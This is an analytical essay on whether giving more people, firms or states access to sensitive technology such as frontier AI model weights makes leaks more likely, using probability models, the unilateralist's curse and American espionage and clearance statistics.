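# Leaks and diffusion as access to sensitive technology widens

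## The claim that wider access means more leaks

Diffusion is the spread of a technology to new holders by any route. A state may buy a technology, receive it from an ally, copy a product it has taken apart, or invent the same thing independently. A leak is narrower and occurs when protected information, files or use of a system pass to someone the owner never authorized to have them, through intent, carelessness or theft. Much diffusion involves no leak. Governments have had to distinguish between the two since the first nuclear weapons, and companies that build advanced AI now must do the same, because both have to decide how many others to give access.

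The claim that more participants mean more leaks dominates discussion of that decision. A participant may be a person, an organization or a state, and the claim means something different for each. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Lara Thurnherr of King's College London considers what Britain and the United States should tell other countries' AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models. She writes that "Sharing information with a greater number of actors increases the probability of a leak" (Thurnherr, 2025). Like most people who make this claim, she offers no argument for it and goes straight on to the consequences.

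Still, there is an argument for the claim. Anyone with access to a secret can leak it, and no vetting can rule that out. One leak is enough, because documents and computer files are easy to copy and recipients can't be made to forget them. Each new participant therefore adds a possible source of leaks without removing any. A new state also brings its ministries, contractors and computer networks, and may attract hostile intelligence services that previously had no way into the project. A thief can target the least careful participant. On this argument, the secret will get out given enough participants and enough years, and a widely shared technology will not stay under anyone's control.

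The argument that wider access means more leaks combines two claims. The first, that an extra participant raises the chance of a leak if nothing else changes, is hard to deny. Most of the disagreement is about the second, that the increase is large enough for wide sharing to mean loss of control. That depends on how likely each participant is to leak, exactly what each one holds, and whether anything else changes as the project grows.

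### The objection to sharing control of AI

People who want several countries to control advanced AI together raise this objection to their own proposals. Forethought, a research organization, has sketched a treaty for a multinational project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) lists "More actors, which could make infosecurity harder" among the drawbacks compared with a project run by the United States alone. Compared with private companies, however, it lists information security as an advantage, because governments might protect the work better than firms do.

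Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge ranks the options in the same order. He expects his proposed partnership between the United States, its allies and private firms to be less secure than a purely national project but more secure than a corporate one. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls the American fear of spies entering through allies legitimate and serious, and traces it to Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed secrets from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. He replies that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with the other members of the Five Eyes (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and that American security agencies could guard the project's computers on American soil. But he says that letting in an adversary would carry an unacceptable risk of theft, so for him which states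 join matters more than how many. Both rankings are judgements without leak data behind them, but they imply that a project can add participants and become more secure if it also gains better protection.

Governments also act on this objection. In April 2026 the White House opposed a plan by Anthropic, an American AI company, to give about 70 more firms access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from public release for fear that hackers would exploit it. The plan would have brought the total to around 120 organizations, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Officials had security concerns and also reportedly doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve everyone without slowing the government's own use. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint" and that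 it was discussing additional parties with the government, as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported. The phrase "security concerns" leaves open whether officials feared theft, careless users, or misuse by the new firms themselves, and each of these dangers comes with a different sort of access.

### Four kinds of access

Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order that governs American classified information, defines access as "the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information". This definition works for documents but poorly for machines, because a person can operate a machine without knowing how it was built, or vote on it without ever touching it.

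The word "democratisation" has caused similar confusion in AI. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) showed that companies use it to mean wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider distribution of the profits, or a wider say in how society governs it. These goals can conflict. For example, a public given a say over an AI system may well choose to restrict most people's access to it.

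Where leaks are concerned, four kinds of access need separate treatment:

- decision rights, meaning a say over what is done with the technology;
- knowledge of how it works;
- use of it;
- possession of a copy.

Having a copy of an AI model means having its weights, the file of numbers learned in training. Anyone with that file and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's involvement.

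In this invented example, ten states jointly pay for an AI model that finds security flaws in software. The states stay the same throughout, and only what each receives changes.

| Each state receives | People with access, all ten states | What one leak gives an outsider | Can the owners undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vote on who may use the model | 20 delegates | Minutes and summaries of test results | No, but the outsider still has no model |
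| Knowledge of how the developers trained it | 50 engineers | The recipe | No, but the outsider still needs chips, data and skilled staff |
| Use of it on the developers' servers | 300 analysts | A working login | Largely, by closing the account, though any harm already done remains |
| A copy of the weights | 40 system administrators | The whole model | No |

The 300 analysts are the largest group and may leak most often, since lending a password is easy and feels harmless, but the 40 administrators can do far more damage. A thief may not need any of them, because ten states now keep the file on ten sets of servers and breaking into one is enough. The risk of the file being copied therefore depends at least as much on how many places store it as on how many people have access.

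The rows also overlap in practice. A delegate cannot vote sensibly without learning something about what the model can do. An analyst who sends the model enough questions can train another model on the answers. This technique, called distillation, transfers some of the original's abilities without anyone accessing the file.

Most writers on AI security treat a stolen copy of a model's weights as the most serious loss. Weights combine the results of expensive computing, data collection and research. According to a RAND analysis quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a thief could in some cases use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could also remove the safeguards and distribute the altered model at scale. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*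 that new training methods will soon matter more than a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger, and that developers must protect them years before they need equal protection for weights. If he is right, the 50 engineers in the example, who know the secret, deserve more worry than their place in the table suggests.

### Insiders, spies and the need to know

Widening access to a secret can make leaks more likely by adding people who might betray it and computers that hackers might break into. Anne Neuberger became chief risk officer of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, after the contractor Edward Snowden gave thousands of the agency's documents to journalists. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, she said the agency had to accept that "trusted insiders could pose real threats". Hackers can break in without an insider's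 help, though an insider's carelessness often makes it easier.

Leaks also differ in who receives the secret. Espionage usually delivers it to a single foreign state, which has good reason to keep it quiet, while public disclosure gives it to everyone. Espionage is usually ranked as the greater danger, but for AI the order can be reversed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats theft by a rival superpower as worrying, but says the public release of a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction could be far worse, because terrorists would then have it and no one could take it back. It also warns that employees might release weights because they believe in unrestricted technology. Such employees have no paymaster, so there are no payments or secret meetings for investigators to trace.

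The oldest defence is to limit what each person sees. Under the American "need to know" rule, an official must determine that a person requires specific information to carry out a lawful government task. A security clearance alone is not enough, since the order titled *Access to Classified Information* requires both eligibility and need to know. Compartmentalization applies the same idea to a whole project by dividing it so that each group sees only its own part. Executive Order 13526 also restricts special access programs, its most sensitive category, to cases where the number of people with access will be "reasonably small". American regulations thus reflect the claim that wider access means more leaks. But the same order tells agencies to make classified information available "to the maximum extent possible" to everyone who qualifies, so the policy is evidently to weigh the risk of larger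 numbers against the usefulness of wider access, with no fixed ceiling. Limiting what each person sees also makes the effect of numbers harder to estimate, since a project that doubles its staff while halving what each person sees has not obviously doubled its risk.

### Two rival views

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane argues that people who ask how widely to share an AI model have skipped a more important question, which is how to arrange the access. He describes a model as both information and a tool. As information, it is a file that "is easily passed on", and the developer can never take it back. As a tool, it can stay on the developer's servers while users send it requests. Shevlane calls this arrangement structured access. It lets the developer allow some uses and block others, require a login, watch for abuse and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

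One argument against sharing information selectively is that users will either know too little to work the technology at all or know enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers tried a middle course with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text. They published the model but withheld the last piece of code needed to generate text, though determined users could find substitute code online.

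Shevlane therefore accepts something close to the leak objection for information, but denies that it applies to use. He acknowledges that limits on use fail unless the developer also stops users from rebuilding the model, which gets harder as more of them collect its answers. A state with only a login also depends on whoever owns the server, and Belfield expects some members of a joint project to want the weights themselves, partly for faster service. If wider membership creates pressure for this riskier kind of access, then the choice of how many states to admit affects the choice of what access to give them.

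The other rival view is the fatalistic one that secrets of this sort erode anyway, so a shorter list of participants only delays the loss. In a good example from Seger and colleagues, Google Research published a method for imitating an artist's style in generated images but withheld the code, citing possible misuse. One person rebuilt the method in 11 days and released it to the public, so it spread through imitation rather than a leak. Seger and colleagues also cite Meta's language model LLaMA, whose weights reached the public about a week after Meta had limited them to approved researchers, and they ask for realism about what such restrictions achieve.

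The image case may not generalize far. The method was already published and ran on a freely available model, so one capable programmer could implement it. Few imitators could fund the training of a leading model from scratch, which *AI Security Priorities* estimates costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

This objection does not rule out a milder fatalism. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls security against a superpower implausible and recommends defending against well-resourced terrorist groups and ideological insiders instead. On that view, giving another ally access changes little about what a rival superpower will eventually learn, but it might still greatly change what a terrorist group can get. Aschenbrenner agrees that secrets are leaking, partly through talk at San Francisco parties, but concludes that the laboratories should be locked down at once. He differs from the fatalists over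 the value of delay. Keeping a secret for two years instead of one does not give anyone permanent control, but it is a large success for someone who needs a year to prepare defences.

### What would count as evidence

Testing the claim that wider access means more leaks requires a leak rate, not just a list of leaks. The rate is the number of leaks divided by the number of people, organizations, or states with access over a stated period, and it should be compared across projects of different sizes that protected secrets of similar value. Any such rate will be too low if some espionage goes undetected. A rate for one kind of access also does not apply to another. American clearance records, for example, mostly concern knowledge of classified information, so they give little guidance on how often analysts lend out logins.

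The most common mistake is to blame wider access for a leak because the leak came afterward. The Mythos affair shows how easily this happens. In the same week as the news of the White House's opposition, Anthropic said it was investigating unauthorized access to the model by a small group in a private online forum. The expansion to 120 organizations had not taken place, so it cannot have caused that incident. Whether the earlier sharing with about 50 organizations caused it depends on how the group got in, which cannot be determined from the order of events.

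Several other things tend to grow with the number of participants, including a project's age and the value of what could be stolen from it. A project that has run for ten years has usually added people, and it has also had ten years in which to leak. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that merging rival AI projects would leave fewer security systems to defend, but that the more valuable target might provoke earlier and more serious attacks. It also separates weaknesses that multiply with the number of projects from those that multiply with people and buildings, so a single very large project could be easier to steal from than several small ones.

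China stole many of the plans for the F-35 fighter. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* links the theft to the complexity of the engineering project and values the aircraft's intellectual property at more than $50 billion. A secret worth that much would have drawn Chinese spies to a small project too, so the theft alone doesn't show how much the project's size added to the risk of theft.

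Knowing who leaked a secret is more useful than knowing when it leaked for judging whether wider access was to blame. If that person would have had access even in a smaller project, the leak is no evidence against having widened it. The historical record is also biased, because a famous leak leads to trials and histories, while a secret that hundreds of people kept until it stopped mattering gets almost no attention. Anyone who reasons only from famous cases will therefore conclude that sharing always ends badly.

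## How the chance of a leak grows with the number of people

The simplest way to put a number on the claim is to suppose that everyone with access has the same small chance of causing a leak in any one year. Call this chance the per-person leak rate, or p. If p is one in a thousand, one person has a 0.999 chance of getting through the year without a leak. Two people who don't influence each other both get through it with a chance of 0.999 × 0.999, and N people with a chance of (1 − p)^N. Keeping the secret for t years means passing the same test t times, so the chance of no leak at all is (1 − p)^(Nt). Every other outcome includes a leak:

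chance of at least one leak in t years = 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

The formula depends on people and years only through their product, the number of person-years of access, so a hundred people who hold a secret for ten years run the same risk as a thousand who hold it for one. While the risk is small, it is close to p × N × t, and doubling the number of people nearly doubles it. If p is one in 10,000, 100 people have about a 1% chance of a leak in a year and 200 people about 2%. The chance rises to 63% with 10,000 people, 86% with 20,000, and more than 99% with 50,000, beyond which adding people barely changes it. Whether an extra participant matters therefore depends on how high a project's risk already is, and that depends mostly on p.

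### An estimate from three scandals

The best-known attempt to measure p comes from research on conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, asked how long a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure could have stayed secret. He counts any leak by a conspirator, deliberate or accidental, as the end of the secret, and he leaves out discovery by outsiders. His formula differs a little from the simple one:

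L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

Here L is the chance that the secret has come out by year t, and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of N people leaks in a single year. Grimes treats this chance as the average number of leaks per year and puts it into the Poisson formula for rare, independent events. If λ events happen on average, the formula gives the chance of none as exp(−λ).

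The two formulas agree for small groups but differ for large ones, because Grimes's yearly rate is a probability and can't exceed one, unlike an average number of leaks. The risk he calculates for a single year therefore never passes 63%, however many people are involved. For the moon landing, he counts 411,000 people, NASA's peak workforce in 1965, and finds that the risk reaches 95% after 3.68 years. With the same p, the simple formula gives 1.8 years.

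The ceiling also makes his answer depend on the unit of time. In a follow-up, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) rescaled p from years to weeks and found that a secret shared by 886,640 drug company employees would reach a 95% risk of leaking in 45 weeks. The yearly version of his formula gives a little over three years for the same employees and p. The simple formula gives 44 weeks in either unit and is safer for large numbers.

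To estimate p, Grimes worked backwards from three secrets that came out. He assumed that each had a 50% chance of exposure by the date when someone in fact exposed it, and solved his formula for p:

p = 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/N)

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Resulting p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the National Security Agency's collection of internet users' data | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
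| The Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI, which helped to convict innocent people | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

The lowest rate means about four leaks a year per million people, and the highest about one a year per 4,000. Grimes chose high headcounts to favour the conspirators, because the more people he assumes kept a secret, the lower the estimated chance that any one of them leaks it. For PRISM he counted the agency's entire staff, and for Tuskegee the present-day officers of the whole Public Health Service. The estimates also depend on the dates he chose. He counted the FBI case from 1992, when the whistleblower Frederic Whitehurst was already writing to his superiors about the tests. Counting from the laboratory's founding in 1932 would have cut p for that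 case by a factor of about ten.

Grimes then used only the lowest rate. At that rate, a group of 1,257 has a 5% risk of a leak over ten years, and a group of 125 has the same risk over a century, which is about 12,500 person-years in both cases. He also concludes that secrets with 1,000 or more participants quickly become untenable. This is hard to square with his own rate, at which 1,000 people have an even chance of keeping a secret for about 170 years. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, the philosopher Ryan Ross calculated that a group of 100 has a risk of about 4% after a century and reaches 95% only after about 7,327 years. Grimes's argument works against theories that require hundreds of thousands of people to stay silent. A shared weapons or AI project would more likely give its most sensitive secrets to hundreds or a few thousand people, and at that size, whether a secret is likely to last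 depends almost entirely on the value of p.

### What the critics found

*Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment Jonathan Jones posted on the journal's website within days of the paper's publication, describes an error that Adam Jacobs had pointed out to him. Grimes had also modelled groups that shrink as their members die. For 5,000 people with an average age of 40 and a p of 5 × 10⁻⁶, his graph showed the risk of exposure rising to 38% after 29 years and then falling. That is impossible, because a secret that has come out can't become secret again.

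The error arose because Grimes applied the latest, smallest group to the whole period. A published notice that March, Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the single yearly rate with a running total of the rates in force at each moment:

L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ [1 − (1 − p)^N(s)] ds)

N(s) is the number of people with access at time s. His main results assumed a constant group, so they stood.

Other readers thought little of the paper remained valid. Martin Robbins pointed out that the remaining formula was a standard one, and that the probability used in it came from three cases, one of which gave an estimate more than 50 times the other two. Richard Tol called the mathematics textbook material and the observations too few to support any conclusion. Chris Bauch, the editor who had handled the paper, replied that applying old mathematics to a new question is ordinary science, that three estimates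 of p are better than none, and that Grimes had cautiously used the lowest. Bauch's defence works for the moon landing, where even the lowest estimate implies quick exposure. It does not help anyone who needs to know p itself, which remains very uncertain because the three estimates differ by a factor of 60.

The choice of cases is a deeper problem, because all three secrets came out and nobody can count those that didn't. If 100 secrets were each held for ten years by 1,000 people who leak at the lowest rate, about four would come out, on average around the fifth year. A researcher who knew only of those four and applied the 50% rule to them would estimate a p about 36 times too high.

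Grimes admits the possible bias but thinks his generous headcounts more than make up for it. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, replies that the size of an institution doesn't even roughly indicate how many people in it know a given secret. If 300 of the agency's 30,000 employees knew about PRISM, the p for that case would be 100 times higher. The two biases push the estimate in opposite directions by unknown amounts, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel. Hagen also dates the Tuskegee deception from 1932, when the study began, instead of 1947, which lengthens it to 40 years and lowers its p to about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. The study wasn't fully secret, though, since its doctors published results in medical journals throughout.

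Another reason not to apply these rates to technology is that in all three cases someone inside an institution came to believe it was doing wrong. An engineer guarding the design of a weapon she thinks is legitimate has less of that motive to leak, though a foreign intelligence service may give her another. The ends of Grimes's range are still useful as low and high values for calculations, though they are not measurements.

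### Five states or twenty

Suppose five states share a secret technology for ten years and each gives 200 people access. In another version of the project, twenty states each give 200 people access. The table gives the chance of at least one leak in each version, with a middle value of p added.

| Per-person rate p | 1,000 people, simple formula | 4,000 people, simple formula | 1,000 people, Grimes's formula | 4,000 people, Grimes's formula |
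|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ | 4% | 15% | 4% | 15% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 39% | 86% | 39% | 84% |
| 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ | 91% | 99.99% | 89% | 99.8% |

At the low rate, quadrupling the number of people nearly quadruples the risk of a leak, but the larger project still has an 85% chance of keeping its secret. At the high rate, the five states will probably lose the secret by themselves, so fifteen more add little risk. Adding members does the most harm at rates in between, where it turns a project that would probably have kept its secret into one that probably won't. Expecting leaks to be very common is therefore a weak reason to oppose adding members, but a much stronger reason to oppose starting the project at all.

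The high-rate row doesn't show how much sooner a larger project tends to leak. The average wait for the first leak is about 1/(Np) years, which at the high rate is four years for 1,000 people and one year for 4,000. Both projects almost certainly leak within the decade, but the smaller one has on average three more years to prepare defences.

The table also shows that a project can quadruple its staff and keep the same risk if it cuts p to a quarter. Forethought and Belfield rely on similar reasoning when they rank a multinational project above private companies for security, but neither says how far p would have to fall.

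### When people and states differ

The simple formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to leak, that people leak independently of one another, and that one leak is always enough. None of these assumptions is quite true, and the resulting errors don't all push the estimate in the same direction.

Take the newcomers. A project usually starts with the people it trusts most and may check later entrants less carefully, or have to accept another government's checks. With N₁ original members at rate p₁ and N₂ newcomers at rate p₂, the risk is

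1 − (1 − p₁)^(N₁t) × (1 − p₂)^(N₂t)

If the 1,000 people from five states leak at the low rate and the 3,000 newcomers at ten times that rate, the ten-year risk is 72%, compared with 15% if everyone leaks at the low rate. If the newcomers leak at a tenth of the low rate, the risk is 5%. Late arrival reduces the risk a little, because newcomers have fewer years in which to leak. A project with 1,000 people for five years and 4,000 for the next five has 25,000 person-years of exposure and a risk of about 10% at the low rate. Fast growth can still outweigh this reduction. In his 2021 paper, Grimes found that a secret shared by 52,765 employees of public health bodies would take 171 weeks to reach a 50% chance of exposure. When he included researchers, and assumed their number grew with the published literature on the disease, it took 50 weeks.

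Leaks may also share a cause. Suppose a project has an even chance of having tight security, so that everyone leaks at the low rate, or slack security, so that everyone leaks at the high one. Its risk is the average of the two:

½[1 − (1 − p_low)^(Nt)] + ½[1 − (1 − p_high)^(Nt)]

The chance of a leak is then 48% for a project of 1,000 people and 58% for one of 4,000. If every project instead had an even mix of careful and careless people, the figures would be 71% and 99%. The number of people matters less when leaks have a common cause, because most of the risk comes from how the project is run. The same calculation applies when a planner doesn't know the leak rate. A planner who thinks the lowest and highest of the three scandal rates are equally likely should also put the risk at 48% and 58%.

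Each state may have its own common cause of leaks, for example if everyone there uses the same ministry network. If each state has a 1% chance per year of losing the secret through its network, the risk for M states over t years is 1 − 0.99^(Mt). Over ten years that gives 40% for five states and 87% for twenty. Tripling the number of users within the same five states would not change this risk, since the thief needs only the network. One leak can also encourage others, but that affects the number of leaks that follow, not the chance of having at least one.

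A foreign intelligence service has limited staff, and can approach only so many people. If it approaches k people a year and each approach succeeds with probability r, the risk from that service is

1 − (1 − r)^(kt)

and N drops out, as long as there are enough people to approach. With 20 approaches a year and a success rate of half a percent, the ten-year risk is 63% whether the project employs 1,000 people or 4,000. This is the most encouraging case for a large project, but it assumes that the service picks its targets blindly. A larger staff gives it more people in debt or with a grievance to choose from, and if better choice doubles its success rate the risk rises to 87%. A new member state that brings in a second hostile service of the same size has the same effect.

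Sometimes an outsider needs several leaks. If a project divides its secret into m parts, each known to a separate group of N/m people, the chance that all the parts leak is

[1 − (1 − p)^(Nt/m)]^m

At the high rate, 1,000 people in four groups have a ten-year risk of about 4%, compared with 91% if everyone knows everything. With 4,000 people in four groups, the risk rises to 70%. Dividing the secret makes the project safer but also more sensitive to growth. As long as the risk is small, it grows with the fourth power of the number of people, so doubling the staff multiplies it by about sixteen.

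This calculation overstates the risk by counting all four parts as lost even if they go to four different outsiders who never combine them. It also understates the risk, by more in a small project, because it leaves out the people who must see the whole to fit the parts together. Ten such people, leaking at the high rate, create a 2.4% risk over ten years by themselves.

Exposing a secret may also take several leaks, because people may not believe the first. Hagen notes that Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, described the National Security Agency's access to the company's data in 2006, and that two of the agency's own employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed relevant information. Little happened until Snowden produced documents. If exposure takes two leaks and the expected number of leaks is λ = pNt, the chance of exposure is 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ). At the low rate, this chance rises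 from 0.08% for 1,000 people to 1.2% for 4,000, so a project four times as large is fifteen times as likely to be exposed. The need for several leaks protects technology much less than it protects scandals, because a buyer who receives a blueprint or a file of model weights can test it without a second witness.

The last departure matters most for treaties. A member state may itself want the technology for purposes that the others have forbidden. Its 200 people are then no longer 200 separate risks. They carry out one government's decision, and checking them individually is useless because they are loyal to it. If s is the chance that this state takes what it wants, the project's risk is

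1 − (1 − s)(1 − p)^(Nt)

If s is 90%, a five-state project has at least a 90% risk of a leak, however discreet the other members are. A twenty-state project without such a risky member has a 15% risk at the low rate. So Belfield's view that the choice of members matters more than their number holds whenever one candidate is much more likely to leak than the rest.

The number of states admitted matters again if nobody can tell which candidate will take the technology. If each state has a 5% chance of taking it, a group of five has a 23% chance of including at least one such state, and a group of twenty has a 64% chance. Part of that risk exists without the treaty, because a state that wants the technology may also try to steal it from outside. Admission adds the difference between the state's chance of success as a member and its chance as an outsider.

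### The unilateralist's curse

People can also release a dangerous technology because they sincerely think it best for everyone. The chance of this grows with the number of such people, just as the chance of a deliberate betrayal grows with the number of potential traitors. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed this with a simple model in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In the model, each of N well-meaning agents can take some step alone, such as publishing a discovery. None of them knows V, the step's true value for the common good. Each agent estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive.

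When V is negative, nobody should act. But if each agent has a chance p of wrongly seeing a benefit, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is the leak formula for a single decision, with honest misjudgement in place of deliberate betrayal. If the errors follow a normal curve and V is −1, so that the harm is as large as a typical error, one agent acts wrongly 16% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues put the group's chance above 50% at four agents, but exact calculation gives 49.9% for four, 58% for five and 97% for twenty. This happens even though no agent is biased or selfish, because the most optimistic agent can act without the others' agreement.

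In this model p depends on how bad the step really is, so it is not a fixed trait of the person. If V is −2, one agent errs only about 2% of the time, but the chance that at least one of twenty errs is about 37%. The curse is therefore strongest where reasonable people disagree, and weaker for a disclosure that nearly everyone can see would be catastrophic. It also weakens if agents share their evidence and so tend to make the same mistakes, though they may then all be wrong at once.

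In one of Bostrom and colleagues' imagined cases, twenty nations could each cool the planet by spraying aerosols. Nineteen decide against it and the twentieth goes ahead. Bostrom and colleagues find the same pattern in journalism, where publication becomes more likely as more reporters have access to a sensitive document. Their main historical example is the hydrogen bomb, whose mechanism was known to perhaps four governments until the late 1970s. Each chose to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it. They argued that undermining nuclear secrecy justified the risk of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa. Reconstruction like this spreads a technology without a leak, so more people can be able to act than were ever given access.

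"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that well-meaning agents become more reluctant to act alone as their number grows. An agent could talk to the others first, or demand stronger evidence before acting. Under the model's assumptions, a lone agent should act on any positive estimate, but each of four agents should act only on an estimate of at least 1, the size of a typical error. The agents could also agree to follow a majority vote. If the action's true value V is −1, a majority of five wrongly favors acting about 3% of the time, while the chance that at least one of the five would act alone is 58%.

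A vote on whether to leak could block leaks that do good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against him. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the leaks that turned out well, and that a vote could include the outsiders whom a decision affects. They accept that lone action may still have done more good than harm overall, if other pressures towards conformity were stronger than the pull towards acting alone. In the model, independent judgement produces too many solo acts, but we can't use it to estimate how many there would be in an organization that already punishes them.

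For a shared project, the curse depends on what each member holds. If twenty states each have a copy of a model's weights, any one of them can publish them. When they vote instead on the use of a single guarded copy, no state can publish it alone, and having more voters may even improve the decision, because errors tend to cancel in a majority. But if every member has a veto, the curse works in reverse, and one mistaken member can block a good use. If a proposed use has a true value of +1, at least one of the twenty will wrongly judge it harmful and block it 97% of the time.

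## Leak rates among people cleared for American secrets

Grimes estimated the leak rate p only from secrets that had come out. A sounder estimate would start with everyone who holds secrets and count how many betray them. Americans with security clearances, the permission needed to see classified information, are the largest group for which both numbers are public.

### The 209 known cases

The Pentagon's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center keeps a database of American spies. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes the 209 people in it. Researchers found them through newspapers, biographies and other published accounts, and searched the files of several federal agencies for missing details. The database includes people convicted of espionage or a closely related crime, and people against whom the evidence was clear but who fled, died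 or bargained for a lesser charge. Herbig says there are undoubtedly other spies who have not been uncovered or whose cases never became public.

She sorts the 209 by when they began spying, which may be decades before anyone noticed.

| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Offenders per year | 2.1 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| Top Secret clearance or higher | 38 | 31 | 26 |
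| Secret or Confidential clearance | 13 | 19 | 11 |
| No clearance at the time | 12 | 21 | 29 |
| Clearance unknown | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Volunteers, where known | 34 of 67 | 47 of 74 | 39 of 66 |
| Caught before passing anything | 6 | 29 | 19 |

Of the 62 people without a clearance, 22 worked through an accomplice who had or had once had access, and another 12 sold what they remembered or had kept from an earlier job. Ten years after his arrest, for example, Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer imprisoned for spying for Russia, began sending his son Nathaniel abroad to sell the Russians more of what he knew. So person-years of access don't stop accumulating when someone leaves a project. Most of the rest passed unclassified material, which breaks American law in some circumstances but would not count as leaking a secret.

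Of the people whose start is known, 120 volunteered and 87 were recruited, 30 of them by family or friends. Foreign intelligence services recruited the other 57, a little over a quarter of the total. The limit on how many people a hostile service can approach applies only to that quarter. The rest volunteered or were recruited by someone close to them, and a larger workforce should include more such people.

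### From a count to a rate

Nobody knows how many Americans held clearances during the Cold War. According to a report quoted by Judicial Watch, a conservative watchdog group, the government produced no comprehensive count before 2010, and the total may at times have been higher than it is now. The first official figure, 4.2 million for 2010, left out people who were eligible for access but not using it, and was later corrected to 4.7 million (Security Magazine, 2012). The total then peaked at 5.1 million in fiscal year 2013 and fell to 4.08 million by October 2016, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2016 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2017).

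More recent counts of cleared people are harder to find. ClearanceJobs (2021), a recruitment site, gives 4.2 million, from ODNI's report for fiscal 2019. *Security Clearance Guide 2026* (Jones) gives 3.7 million for the end of fiscal 2023 and credits ODNI, but this is a second-hand figure on a job board's blog.

All these totals count everyone with a clearance, whether or not they see anything secret. In October 2016 only 2.84 million of the 4.08 million were "in access", meaning that officials had also briefed them and given them access to classified information. The others held clearances in case they needed them.

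To get p, I divide the number of offenders per year by the number of people who could have offended. Thirty-seven people with clearances began spying in the 26 years from 1990 to 2015, or 1.4 a year. The table uses several denominators because the average number of clearance holders over that period is unknown.

| Offenders counted | Divided by | p | Roughly one a year in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 with clearances | 5.1 million (the 2013 peak) | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.6 million people |
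| 37 with clearances | 4 million eligible | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 million people |
| 37 with clearances | 2.84 million in access | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 million people |
| 26 with Top Secret or higher | 1.21 million in access at that level | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 million people |
| All 67, with or without clearances | 4 million eligible | 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 million people |

The simplest estimate, in the second row, is about a tenth of the lowest rate that Grimes found. At that p, a secret kept for ten years has a 0.4% chance of leaking if 1,000 people share it and a 1.4% chance if 4,000 do. If these figures were right, the difference between five states and twenty would hardly matter.

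### Why the true rate is higher

The rate in the table counts only people who were caught and whose cases became public, which can take decades. Marta Velazquez, a lawyer at several American government agencies, began working for Cuban intelligence in 1983, and the public learned of it 30 years later. The share of spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37% in the earliest group to 18% in the latest, which Herbig finds encouraging. But at least some of that decline comes from when she stopped counting. Nobody who began after 2010 could have reached five years by the time she closed her list in 2015, and a successful spy from the 2000s may still be at work.

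A count of convictions can miss many leaks to the press. Herbig reports that agencies referred 153 leaks of classified information to the Justice Department from 2005 to 2009. The department opened 26 investigations and identified 14 suspects, but none of this led to an indictment, so a p based on convictions leaves out all 153. Including them gives about 31 leaks a year among 4.7 million cleared people, or 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ per person per year, which is eighteen times the spy rate and slightly above Grimes's lowest estimate. At that rate, the ten-year risk of a leak is 6% for 1,000 people and 23% for 4,000.

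Even 153 is probably far too low, since agencies refer only the leaks they notice and object to. Defenders of leakers point to counts of hundreds of leaks a year, many of which come from the government itself to test reactions or shape a story. Two hundred unauthorized leaks a year among 4 million people would mean a p of 5 × 10⁻⁵. That is well over a hundred times the rate for convicted spies, and the difference comes entirely from what counts as a leak. Letting a fact slip to a reporter is different from handing over a reactor design, so the true figure for technology is probably nearer the lower end. I can't see how to narrow it much further with public data.

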